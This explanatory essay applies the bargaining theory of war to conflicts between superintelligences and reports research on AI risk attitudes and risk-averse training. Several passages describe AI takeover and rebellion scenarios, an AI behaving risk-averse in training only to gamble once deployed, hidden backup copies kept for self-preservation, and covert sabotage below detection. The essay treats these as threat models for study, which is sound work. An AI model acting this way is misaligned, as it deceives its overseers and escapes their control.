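# The costs of war and the bargaining range between risk-neutral superintelligences

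## What is a bargaining range, and how does costly fighting create one?

A bargaining range is the set of ways to divide a disputed prize that both rivals prefer to fighting over it. The term belongs to the bargaining theory of war, the part of political science that treats war as a failed negotiation. Most later work on the theory starts from the version in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon wrote about states, but the mathematics applies to any two rivals that can either fight or make a deal, and philosophers and AI researchers have recently applied the theory to conflicts that involve artificial intelligence.

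Suppose two superintelligences, AI systems that far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, want the same resource, such as energy or raw material. Each acts as a single agent with its own goals. The stake is everything they are contesting, and they can either fight for it or agree on how to divide it. Both are risk-neutral, which means that each values a gamble over the stake at its average payoff. Each therefore values half the stake exactly as much as an even chance of getting all of it.

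### The puzzle of costly war

Fighting uses up resources, so rivals have less to divide after a war than before it. If both can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could divide the stake that way immediately and keep the resources that fighting would have used up. It is not obvious why rational rivals would ever fight instead.

Fearon describes war as always inefficient in hindsight. Even a victor whose gains outweighed its losses would have done better to reach the same result without fighting, and so would the loser. Both sides know in advance that fighting will bring losses, so both have a reason to look for a deal first. An explanation of war between rational rivals therefore has to include what stopped them from finding a deal.

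Earlier scholars mostly explained war by the desire for gain, according to Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025). On this view, Germany fought Britain and France in the First World War for status and empire, and Saddam Hussein fought his neighbours for territory or prestige. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita formalized the idea in the early 1980s, arguing that war can be rational if each side expects more from fighting, after costs, than from staying at peace. Fearon objected that this comparison leaves out possible deals, since a rival may prefer war to the status quo and still prefer some third arrangement to war. Lake and Wan report that the bargaining view has since displaced the older one in widely used textbooks.

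### Fearon's model, step by step

Two rivals, A and B, dispute a stake whose total value is scaled to 1. Each possible division is a number x between 0 and 1, where A receives x and B receives 1 − x. Because both sides are risk-neutral, a share of x is worth x to whoever holds it.

Fearon treats war as a lottery. Side A wins with probability p and takes the whole stake; with probability 1 − p, side B wins and takes it. Each side also pays a cost, c_A or c_B, whichever of them wins, and both costs are greater than zero. A's average payoff from fighting is

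p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A,

and by the same sum B's is 1 − p − c_B. (A war need not be all-or-nothing for this to hold. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War* (2023), a set of lecture slides, points out that p can equally stand for the proportion of the resource that A ends up holding.)

These payoffs fix what each side will settle for. A can always choose to fight, so it will refuse any share smaller than p − c_A, which is A's reservation value: the smallest share it will accept rather than fight. B's reservation value is 1 − p − c_B. If B insists on at least that much, the most it will let A have is p + c_B. A division x is therefore better than war for both sides whenever

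p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

That interval is the bargaining range. Subtracting the lower end from the upper cancels p and leaves a width of c_A + c_B. A change in relative strength therefore moves the range without changing its width, so a stronger A gets a better deal, but the room for agreement stays the same. Slantchev (2014), in *Rationalist Theories of War*, gets the same result by adding the two sides' minimum terms. They sum to 1 − (c_A + c_B), which is less than the whole stake, and the remainder is the surplus the two sides can share by avoiding war. The division x = p always lies inside the range, because it gives each side what it would win on average in a war without the cost of fighting.

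Fearon gives the example of two players, A and B, who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so neither will accept less than $30. The bargaining range therefore contains every split that gives A between $30 and $70, and its $40 width is the sum of the two players' costs of war. At either end of the range, one player is indifferent between the deal and war, so Fearon, counting in whole dollars, lists the splits that leave both strictly better off as those from $31 to $69.

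Where in the range the players settle depends on how they bargain, which the model does not specify. If A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows B's costs, A demands $70, and B accepts the remaining $30 because it can get no more by fighting. If B makes the demand instead, B gets $70 and A gets $30.

### Why both sides cannot gain from war

The older view is harder to defend once the model includes the existing division. Say A already holds $20 of the $100 and B holds $80, with the odds and costs as before. War is worth $30 to A, $10 more than it has. A is dissatisfied in Slantchev's sense, meaning it would rather fight than keep the existing division. On the older view, that motive is enough to explain a war.

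But war is worth only $30 to B as well, and B already holds $80. B would rather hand over anything up to $50 than fight, and A will drop the matter for $10 or more, so the division will change without a war. Slantchev shows that this holds generally. The two sides' present holdings always add up to the whole stake, and their values for war always add up to less, so at least one side must hold more than it could expect to win by fighting. If they agree on the odds, at most one side can be dissatisfied, and the other will always prefer conceding enough to satisfy it over going to war. If the existing division already lies inside the range, it will not change, because neither side has a credible reason to attack and any shift would need the consent of the side it hurts.

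### Costs as a fraction of the stake

The symbols c_A and c_B measure the damage from war relative to what a side could win. Fearon remarks that if two states have little to gain from beating each other, their costs in this sense are large even when neither expects to suffer much harm. The converse matters more for superintelligences with a great deal to contest, because their costs in this sense can be small even when the damage is large. If war still costs each side $20 but the prize rises from $100 to $1,000, each side values war at $480, and the bargaining range runs from $480 to $520. The range is still $40 wide, but it has fallen from 40% of the prize to 4%.

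Other costs grow in proportion to the stake. The MIT slides distinguish the money, troops and aircraft that a war consumes from the damage it does to the resource the two sides are fighting over. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, models this damage by assuming that fighting destroys a share d of the stake, whoever wins. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. In Fearon's notation, A's cost is pd and B's is (1 − p)d, so the costs add up to d and the bargaining range is d wide. The likelier winner bears more of the cost because it is more likely to end up with the damaged resource. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives an example with even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so A's share can fall anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. As a share of the stake, this range would be the same for a power station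 and a planet if war destroyed a fifth of either.

Costs can also be so high that a threat of war is not credible. Suppose A has a one in ten chance of winning the $100, and fighting would cost it $20. Its value for war is $10 − $20, or minus $10. A would do better to give up everything it has than to start a war, and B can work this out too, so A cannot use the threat to win any concession. If B does not want to fight over the existing division either, that division stands.

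The range is as wide as the combined costs only while neither side's value for war is negative. A share cannot be less than $0, so in this case the range starts at $0 instead of minus $10. It runs up to $30, which makes it $10 narrower than the $40 the two sides would spend on a war. With even odds and a cost of $60 each, neither side can credibly threaten the other, and every division of the $100 is better than war for both.

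A side with no credible threat may still keep part of what is in dispute. In an example from Slantchev, A and B dispute $100, war would cost each of them $20, and B is certain to lose. War is therefore worth minus $20 to B, which would give up the whole $100 to avoid it. But A would net only $80 from winning a war, so it also gains from any deal that gives it more than $80. B may therefore keep up to $20, because fighting would cost A that much.

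### What the result depends on

The first of Fearon's three assumptions behind the bargaining range is that there is one true probability of victory. The rivals must know that it exists, but they don't need to know what it is. In the $100 game, two players who each felt certain of winning would each value war at $80, so no split would satisfy both. But as rational agents, they would know that they could not both be right and that, at the true probability, some splits would leave both better off than war.

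The next assumption is that neither side is risk-seeking, meaning that neither would prefer an even chance of getting everything to getting half for certain. Risk-neutral agents satisfy this because they are indifferent between the two, and risk aversion would widen the range further.

Finally, the prize has to be divisible. If the only possible outcomes were "all to A" and "all to B", both might lie outside the range, and a small cost of fighting would not be enough to keep the peace. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it matters much in practice, because rivals have several ways around it. They can make side payments, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. As late as 1898, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts,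 or take turns. Fearon admits that taking turns has its limits among humans. Nobody in 1870 proposed that two princes alternate on the Spanish throne, but the obstacle was that the idea would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home, rather than anything about the throne itself.

Powell takes the point about lotteries further. Suppose a prize worth 1 is indivisible, each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize's value. Fighting is worth 0.4 to each side, while a coin toss for the undamaged prize is worth 0.5. Both sides always prefer a toss with the same odds as the war, so a bargaining range exists even when the prize can't be divided. But there may be no assurance that the loser of the toss will hand the prize over, and Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a problem of trust. The MIT slides still list indivisible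 goods as a separate cause of war. Powell's view is more convincing for the two superintelligences, because energy and raw material can be finely divided anyway, and a risk-neutral agent loses nothing by accepting a fair lottery in place of a share.

The model makes two further assumptions. The first, which Slantchev states explicitly, is that peace has no costs, or at least lower costs than war. The second is that each rival is rational and acts as a single agent. Fearon deliberately set aside leaders who misjudge their interests and those who enjoy the spoils of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Lake and Wan consider doubts about decision-makers' rationality the main remaining challenge to the theory. These concerns apply less to a superintelligence that reasons well and bears its own losses, so the model may fit such agents better than it fits the governments Fearon built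 it for.

Goldstein, a philosopher, applies the model only to a war between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He excludes much stronger systems because the cost of a conflict shrinks as the gap in power grows, which is why humans do not bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. Two superintelligences of comparable strength would not face that gap, and work on such rivals has begun. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post last revised in July 2026, has two AI agents exchange demands over a contested resource. If they lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70%, each falls back on an outside option, which may be conflict.

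Fearon finds two explanations that hold up for why rational states fight even though a bargaining range exists. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or costs that the other does not, and has reason to bluff about them, so the two can miss a deal that both would have taken. The second is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one would have an incentive to break it later, and the other knows this. Most formal work in the decade after 1995 pursued private information, but Powell thinks it explains some history poorly, and gives the approach of the Second World War as his example. During 1939, Britain grew more certain of what Hitler wanted and less willing to grant it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if uncertainty had been the main obstacle to a settlement.

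## Why does risk neutrality make costs the only source of the range?

When both rivals are risk-neutral, the bargaining range in Fearon's model is as wide as their combined costs of war, whatever the odds of winning. A risk-neutral side values each extra percentage point in its chance of winning at one per cent of the stake, so when A's odds improve, B loses exactly what A gains and the width stays the same. If war had no costs, the two sides' values for war would add up to the whole stake, peace would leave nothing extra to share, and the range would shrink to the single division x = p.

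Rivals that are not risk-neutral can have room for a deal even when war has no costs. Economists describe an agent's attitude to risk with a utility function, u(x), which gives the value the agent places on each share x of the stake. The agent chooses the option with the highest average utility. A risk-neutral agent's function is a straight line, u(x) = x. A risk-averse agent's function flattens as x grows, because each further slice of the stake is worth less than the one before. Fearon remarked that two risk-averse rivals would have a bargaining range even if fighting had no costs for either of them.

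### Risk aversion when war is free

Suppose A and B have even odds in a war that costs nothing, and each values a share x of the stake at √x. The whole stake is worth 1 to A and an empty share is worth 0, so war has an average utility of 0.5. A guaranteed quarter of the stake is also worth √0.25 = 0.5. A quarter is therefore A's certainty equivalent, the sure share it likes exactly as much as the gamble, and A will accept anything larger. Likewise, B will let A have up to three quarters. Both prefer any split that gives A between 0.25 and 0.75 to war.

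Now let A be risk-neutral while B keeps its square-root utility. A insists on at least 0.5 and B still settles for 0.25, so A's share can fall anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. One risk-averse side is enough to create a bargaining range, but no split in that range gives B more than half. If both sides are risk-neutral, the even split is the only one both would accept, and neither side prefers it to fighting.

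An agent's risk premium is the gap between what it would win on average and its certainty equivalent. In the square-root example, each side wins half the stake on average and would settle for a quarter of it, so each has a risk premium of 0.25. When war has no costs, the width of the range is the sum of the two risk premiums. A risk-neutral agent's premium is zero by definition, so the range between two such agents comes only from the costs of war.

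Unlike the costs in Fearon's model, risk premiums also depend on the odds of winning, so risk aversion creates the least room for a peaceful settlement when one side is much stronger. With square-root utility, A's certainty equivalent is p² and B's is (1 − p)², so the range in a war without costs is 2p(1 − p) wide. The width is 0.5 at even odds but only 0.18, from 0.81 to 0.99, if A has a 90% chance of winning. If A is certain to win, the range disappears because the war no longer involves any risk.

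Risk-seeking rivals are the opposite case. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives the example of an agent that values matter by the square of its amount. Such an agent would give up an even chance of the whole stake only for about 71% of it or more. Two of them would together demand more than the whole stake, so if war cost nothing, no split would satisfy both.

Fearon notes that a risk attitude always concerns a particular quantity. A superintelligence that needs more and more matter for each equal gain in results could be risk-neutral about results but risk-averse about matter. The bargaining range is affected by its risk attitude toward the thing in dispute.

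### War that destroys part of the stake

When the cost of war is that fighting destroys a share d of the stake, as in Powell's version of the model, the range has width d. It runs from A's value for war, p(1 − d), up to p(1 − d) + d. For example, suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of the stake. A will accept anything above 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. B will accept anything above 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which leaves A at most 0.73. The range is therefore a tenth of the stake wide. At even odds it would run from 0.45 to 0.55, which is the same width.

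If each side also spends its own resources on the war, those costs widen the range to d + c_A + c_B. Uncertainty about the damage makes no difference to risk-neutral rivals, because they care only about the average. They treat a war with a 1% chance of destroying everything and a 99% chance of destroying nothing the same as a war that is sure to destroy 1%.

The width does depend on p if one side's victory is more destructive than the other's. Suppose A again has a 70% chance of winning, and that A's victory would destroy a tenth of the stake but B's would destroy three tenths. War is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 to A and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to B, so A's share can be anything from 0.63 to 0.79. The width of 0.16 is the average share that the war would destroy.

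The table gives the shares that A could receive in a deal at even odds, for each pair of risk attitudes.

| Risk attitudes | Free war | War that destroys a tenth of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Both risk-neutral | 0.5 only | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| A risk-neutral, B square-root | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.775 |
| Both square-root | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.225 to 0.775 |

When both rivals have square-root utility, the bargaining range is already half the stake wide without any destruction, and the destruction adds only 0.05. The destruction creates the whole range when both rivals are risk-neutral, so the size of d matters far more to them.

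### Rivals that want different things

So far A and B have disputed a single resource. If they dispute several and value them differently, a bargaining range can exist even when war has no costs and both sides are risk-neutral. Suppose they dispute supplies of energy and metal. A values all the energy at 0.7 and all the metal at 0.3, B has the reverse values, and the value each side places on a good is proportional to the amount it gets. A costless war with even odds gives each side an even chance of getting both goods, which is worth 0.5. If they agree that A takes the energy and B takes the metal, each gets 0.7 for certain.

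Both sides also prefer some less even deals to war. A would do as well with five sevenths of the energy and no metal as it would by fighting, since 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. B could give A all the energy and up to two sevenths of the metal and still do at least as well as it would by fighting. None of this room for agreement comes from the cost of fighting or from a dislike of risk.

Tomasik describes two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even at the expense of their habitats. If each side has an even chance of winning and values total victory at 100, its expected value is 50. But the welfarists could concentrate on the animals that ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on, and preserve some of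 everything else. Tomasik supposes both sides might value this compromise at 60. Such a compromise is possible whenever their values are not complete opposites, because each side can give up things that matter little to it and a lot to the other.

In an example from *Moral Trade*, Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty, and in return Paul stops eating meat, which he would not do for the animals' sake. Victoria cares much more about animals than about poverty, and Paul has the opposite priorities, so both think they have gained.

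Trade also changes how much rivals arm. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* compares several rules for splitting a contested resource between rivals that can also trade. When the gains from trade are large, at least one rule can keep the peace without either side arming, but when the gains are small enough, the rivals arm under every rule.

But gains from trade only create a bargaining range if war would end them. In the energy and metal example, the loser is left with nothing to trade. If the war instead left each side with half of both goods, they could swap afterwards and still reach 0.7 each. They would lose nothing by fighting first, so trade would give them no reason to prefer peace.

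Superintelligences may also have less to trade than states do. If A could make energy out of metal, and B metal out of energy, without loss, neither would care which good it held, and a swap would gain them nothing. The better the rivals are at converting resources, the closer they come to wanting the same thing. Even with perfect conversion, one rival might be more impatient and give up a large amount of energy later for a smaller amount now, or it might object strongly to a use of resources that the other could easily do without. The claim that costs are the only source of the range holds for a single resource that each rival values linearly and only for its own use.

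### Would a superintelligence be risk-neutral?

An agent is risk-neutral about resources if the amount it gets of what it wants grows in proportion to the matter and energy it controls. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) illustrates this with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible on average. If each extra unit of resources makes one extra paperclip, the AI is risk-neutral about resources. Suppose it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe by rebelling against humans, and would get nothing if it failed. To keep it from rebelling, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe.

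In Fearon's model, a risk-neutral AI with a 0.5 chance of winning and no cost of fighting has a reservation value of half the disputed good. Thornley and MacAskill see several problems with paying an AI that much, besides the expense. The AI might soon be strong enough to seize the rest, and it might not believe the offer.

They propose training AI systems to be risk-averse instead. Their example is an AI that values w dollars' worth of resources at

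u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This function never exceeds 1, so even the universe is worth no more than 1 to the AI, and a few hundred dollars is worth almost as much. The AI again has a 50% chance of a successful takeover, and thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise. It will cooperate for a promised payment of x dollars if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is greater than 0.5, which happens when x reaches about $394. If the AI thought payment less likely than a successful takeover, no offer would be enough.

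The contrast is just as large when both rivals are superintelligences. Suppose two agents with this utility function have even odds in a costless war over a galaxy. Each would accept about $69 for certain in place of an even chance of the whole galaxy, so both would prefer almost any division of it to war. Two risk-neutral agents in the same position could agree only on an even split.

There are reasons to expect superintelligences to be closer to risk-averse. Shulman argues in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that very different goals lead to risk aversion about resources, with a narrow class of exceptions. Many goals run out of uses for resources. An AI that wanted to keep one city safe, for instance, would gain little from a second galaxy. Even an agent with many aims will usually spend on the most important ones first, so later resources go to things it cares about less.

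However, a superintelligence that is easily satisfied has little reason to contest a galaxy. Those that do are more likely to have goals that can always be furthered with more matter and energy. Linear goals could therefore be common among rivals even if they were rare among AI systems generally.

Risk aversion also tends to matter less when the stake is small compared with what the rivals already own. Suppose A and B have square-root utility over everything they hold, and each already owns 100 times the stake. If war cost nothing and the odds were even, the bargaining range would run only from about 0.4994 to 0.5006 of the stake. Two very large powers in a border dispute could therefore behave almost exactly like risk-neutral agents, even if neither would gamble its whole territory on a coin toss.

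An agent that expects many separate disputes may also do better, by its own standards, to be risk-neutral in each one, because its wins and losses will roughly average out. A sufficiently thoughtful AI might therefore abandon its risk aversion.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that this argument does not apply to their utility function. It has constant absolute risk aversion, which means the agent's choices between gambles do not change as it gets richer. If such an agent would turn down each of several independent gambles, it would also turn down all of them together. No one can lead it through a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. They concede that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks unwise. They argue only that an AI with such preferences would have no obvious reason to give them up.

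An agent can also be nearly risk-neutral over small amounts and very risk-averse over large ones. In another of their examples, the AI's utility function bends 10,000 times more slowly. The AI is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it looks almost perfectly risk-neutral. Yet it would accept about $3.94 million to give up a 50% chance of taking over the universe. We can therefore learn little from small bets about how an AI would bargain over a planet.

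### Risk attitudes in current AI systems

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered language models a choice between an even chance of 20 game tokens or nothing and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral agent should switch to the sure amount at about 10. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. A switch at 9.49 counts as neutral because the sure offers rose one token at a time.

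Newer models more often calculate the average payoff and act on it. Most older models also calculated it correctly when they chose against it, but they more often based their choice on other details of the situation. The trend therefore does not seem to come from better arithmetic. Acting on the average may be only a habit for answering questions about gambles, so the trend is weak evidence that more capable systems will have linear goals.

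A second test used dollars, with the average payoff rising from $10 to $10 million. The gamble paid either half or one and a half times the average. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 rose from about 5% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. An agent with square-root utility and no other wealth would give up about 7% at every level. Two smaller models with public weights, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral at every level. Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why the larger models grew more cautious. The models may be copying how people behave when stakes rise, or their safety training may have taught them to take more care when more depends on the choice.

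The researchers also told models that their tokens would determine real rewards, such as extra processors for an AI system or money for a person. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one such reward, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were towards the sure amount.

Claude Opus 5 was the most cautious of the leading models, and was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. It chose the 14 and explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were offered a guaranteed 34, but they compared this with the gamble's average of 45 and took the gamble. Whether a model looks risk-neutral therefore depends partly on whether it treats what it is offered as something to maximize.

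All of these choices were hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they may not predict what a model would do when it acts on its own. The tests also do not distinguish disliking risk from having no use for more of the reward. The distinction hardly matters for a bargaining range, since either would lower the share that an agent accepts.

Risk attitudes also differ between models. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six models by caution on three tasks, and five of them never moved by more than one place between tasks. If such differences persist, two superintelligences from different developers might have different risk attitudes. Most of the deals in the range would then favor the less cautious side, as they did when A was risk-neutral and B was not.

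### Training an AI to be risk-averse

Developers might be able to choose an AI's risk attitude. Thornley and MacAskill suggest adding risk aversion to the document that describes how an AI should behave and training the AI on that document, or rewarding risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions. In a more ambitious method, the developer offers the AI a choice, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, trains it to choose according to the target utility function, and pays out the winnings for the AI to spend.

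The paper suggests that risk aversion would be easier to train than obedience to instructions, because a developer can calculate the right answer to every gamble. It also conjectures that the training would change what an AI ultimately wants. A rational AI that valued paperclips linearly, and knew how many it could make from its resources, would not be risk-averse about those resources. Training would have to change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality, and damaging its beliefs or rationality would make it perform poorly on other tasks.

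Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a version of the first method on two Gemma and two Qwen models. They wrote a short description of a risk-averse character, including the $394 example's utility function, and gave it to one copy of each model. They then trained another copy to respond as the first one did, without giving it the description. Both trained Gemma models came close to matching the copies given the description. The Qwen models improved much less on average, although the best-trained versions did well on questions in a different format. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every item in a test of whether it would still accept a favourable gamble.

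The main doubt is whether risk aversion learned at low stakes would hold at high ones. Developers can only afford to train on small gambles, and they cannot safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill report that in early experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. They also warn that an AI might already have ambitious goals and understand that it is in training. It could then make risk-averse choices until its developers deployed it, and go back to gambling once the prize was large enough.

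## What would a war on Earth cost two superintelligences?

Two risk-neutral superintelligences that want the same resource can bargain only over what a war between them would waste or destroy. On Earth, that could range from a few days of computing to most of the planet's industry. How much this loss matters to them depends on what else the winner would gain and how long it is willing to wait.

### The kinds of cost

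Goldstein mentions several costs of a war between humans and AI systems. Both sides spend resources on weapons instead of on things they want, people die, and the fighting wrecks infrastructure. For two superintelligences, the infrastructure would mostly be the computing hardware, factories and power stations they use to run and grow. Destroying a data centre reduces what the winner can take over, and the computing power and energy each side uses to fight are lost whoever wins.

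War and rebuilding also take time, which delays both sides' growth. Meanwhile they may be too weak to resist a third party that stayed out, such as another AI or an alliance of states. They would also lose any cooperation they had, such as sharing a power grid, buying each other's chips or watching for common threats.

Some of these costs overlap. The loss of a factory and the delay while its owner rebuilds it are largely the same loss measured in two ways, so counting both would overstate the cost of war. Other losses are partly transfers. If the war sets A back by a year while B keeps growing, B becomes more likely to win and so gains much of what A loses. The bargaining range widens only by the two rivals' combined net loss.

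### Deaths, copies and backups

In wars between states, the worst losses are usually the deaths of soldiers and civilians and the grief those deaths cause. A superintelligence might suffer nothing comparable. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) considers software emulations of human brains. Anyone with the hardware could copy, save and delete these emulations. The paper uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

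Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could completely destroy the other in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. If the inhabitants each care about their own survival, attacking gives every one of them a 90% chance of dying. A superorganism, by contrast, would make new copies of its lost members and run them on hardware built with the spoils of war. Shulman considers this loss no worse than routine, because the superorganism's members already delete and replace one another every day.

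In this example, the attacker loses only the hardware that the copies ran on and whatever they had learned since their last backup. With hourly backups, each copy loses at most an hour's learning. The argument depends on the copies accepting deletion. If a superintelligence acts as a single agent, its copies probably would, because it would treat them as means to its goals. If each copy wanted above all to keep running, the group would count its losses much as a human population does.

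Domestic politics would also disappear, with mixed effects on the cost of war. A superintelligence has no citizens to bear its losses, but it also has no voters to punish it for starting a war and no public to inflame. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a post about states racing to develop human-level AI, points out that expensive arms races lead governments to stir up hatred of the enemy, and that this hatred can later force them to fight.

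Human deaths could harm the two AIs while people run the power stations and chip factories. Once machines can do all of this work, the deaths would not harm the AIs unless they cared about people for other reasons.

Backups make each loss less serious, but they could also make the war much longer, because the winner would have to find every copy of its rival or stay on guard for as long as one might survive. The same post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's description of an AI that hides thousands of backup copies on insecure computers around the world, ready to carry on if someone removes the original.

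### A short war in software

Two superintelligences would lose the least in a war for control of computers. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* gives two reasons why they might lose less in such a war than sides did in earlier ones. An AI can be copied for free, and the rivals may believe that a war which starts in cyberspace will stay there. An AI could also attack only chosen systems, whereas a nuclear weapon destroys everything nearby. If one superintelligence took over its rival's data centres through their software, it would have both sets of machines in working order. If the fight lasted a week and used all of both sides' computing power, they would lose little more than a week's work.

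The cost of a war depends heavily on how much of its own hardware the loser destroys before losing control of it. Suppose each side owns half the world's computing hardware, and they are fighting only over that hardware. If the winner captures the loser's machines intact, the war destroys none of the stake. If the loser first wrecks half of its own machines, the war destroys a quarter of the stake, and if it wrecks all of them, the war destroys half.

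A quick takeover may also be harder than it sounds. The post reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks attackers have the advantage in cyberspace but expects AI to help defenders more, because software can look for weaknesses faster than human defenders can. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe think that the first cyberattacks or drone swarms favour the attacker, but that a continued build-up on both sides eventually favours the defender, who finds and closes the gaps. They also warn that such predictions have a poor record. Before the First World War, people assumed that attackers had the advantage, but defenders did.

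If both superintelligences defended their software well, the war would either drag on or spread to power lines and factories, where it is harder to win without breaking things. Both could therefore lose more in a war because they are good at defence.

A large gap in power would also keep costs down, as Goldstein remarks, because the stronger side could win before the weaker one did much damage. Rapid growth could open such a gap. Shulman discusses economies of emulations that double in size every few weeks. If both rivals doubled every month, one with a six-month lead would be 64 times as large as the other.

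*AI and the Probability of Conflict* observes that even a dominant state would be vulnerable to nuclear retaliation if it tried to stop a challenger from developing advanced AI. A superintelligence that was far ahead would face the same danger from a weaker rival with nuclear weapons, unless it could first disable those weapons through their control software. So a large lead in power keeps the stronger side's losses low only if the weaker side has no weapon that stays dangerous however far behind it falls.

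### How the damage could be much greater

Two superintelligences that came to power soon would probably depend on the same few factories. In the mid-2020s, the Dutch company ASML was the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of those chips. If a war destroyed either company's plants, neither side could easily replace its hardware until someone rebuilt the supply chain. Backups would not help, since a saved mind still needs hardware to run on. The problem would shrink once each superintelligence had its own chip factories in several places.

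A nuclear war would do more general damage. Besides the blasts, an explosion high in the atmosphere can send out an electromagnetic pulse that damages power grids and electronics across a region. If smoke blocked the sun, any resulting famine would kill people rather than machines, but solar panels would also produce less power.

The losing side may add to the destruction on purpose. A superintelligence that expects to lose everything gains nothing by leaving its factories intact, unless it shares some of the winner's goals. It might wreck the factories to carry out an earlier threat, or to slow the winner while its hidden backups recover.

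*The Polarity Problem* warns that several superintelligences could fall into long, ineffectual warfare, with humanity as a civilian casualty. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* describes one form this could take, in which each side holds back the other's productive capacity through many small acts of damage, each just below the level the other can detect. If advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, the post adds, such a conflict could become a huge drain on resources, which might be one of the few limits on its intensity. Two rivals that each put 40% of their computing power into such a war for 50 years would each lose the equivalent of 20 years' work, even if no machine were damaged.

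How long the damage lasts depends on how fast the winner can grow. Suppose a war destroys 90% of the world's industry. At 3% annual growth, roughly the world economy's rate in recent decades, recovery would take about 78 years. An economy that doubled every month would recover in under four months. The second figure assumes that growth resumes at its pre-war pace, which is doubtful if the war destroyed the only factories that could make advanced chips.

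### Ten years of delay

If the winner can rebuild everything the war destroyed, it permanently loses only time. Suppose that it would have settled every galaxy it could reach, but the war delays its expansion into space by ten years. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and each year a few of them move too far away for even light sent from Earth to reach them.

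Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that we can still influence the affectable universe. It is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a very small fractional cut in the radius takes about three times that fraction off the volume:

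3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 ÷ 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, or about three galaxies out of some 20 billion. A ten-year delay would therefore lose about two billionths of the stake, or roughly 30 galaxies. The fraction is much the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster. By Ord's figures, a million-year delay would lose only about 0.02%, and it would take about 50 million years to lose 1%. These figures are based on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

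Stars also burn up fuel while nobody is using their energy. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that each second of delay in colonizing our local supercluster of galaxies forgoes about 10^29 human lives that computers could have simulated. But galaxies last for billions of years, so this loss is a tiny fraction of the total. Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of never colonizing space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a ten-year delay would lose at most one part in 100 million of the total, which is up to five times Ord's figure.

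Ord gives a reason to think the wasted starlight matters little. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. If a civilization could harness energy in a way like this, the starlight lost before it arrived would be small compared with the energy still available.

Writers who ask whether an AI would bother to keep humans alive have reached similar figures. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that sparing humanity would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. AIs would probably give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. A comment on the post *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the gain from killing humans at between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. Ord's yearly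 figure implies a loss of about a sixtieth of a billionth for a month's delay, which is within that range.

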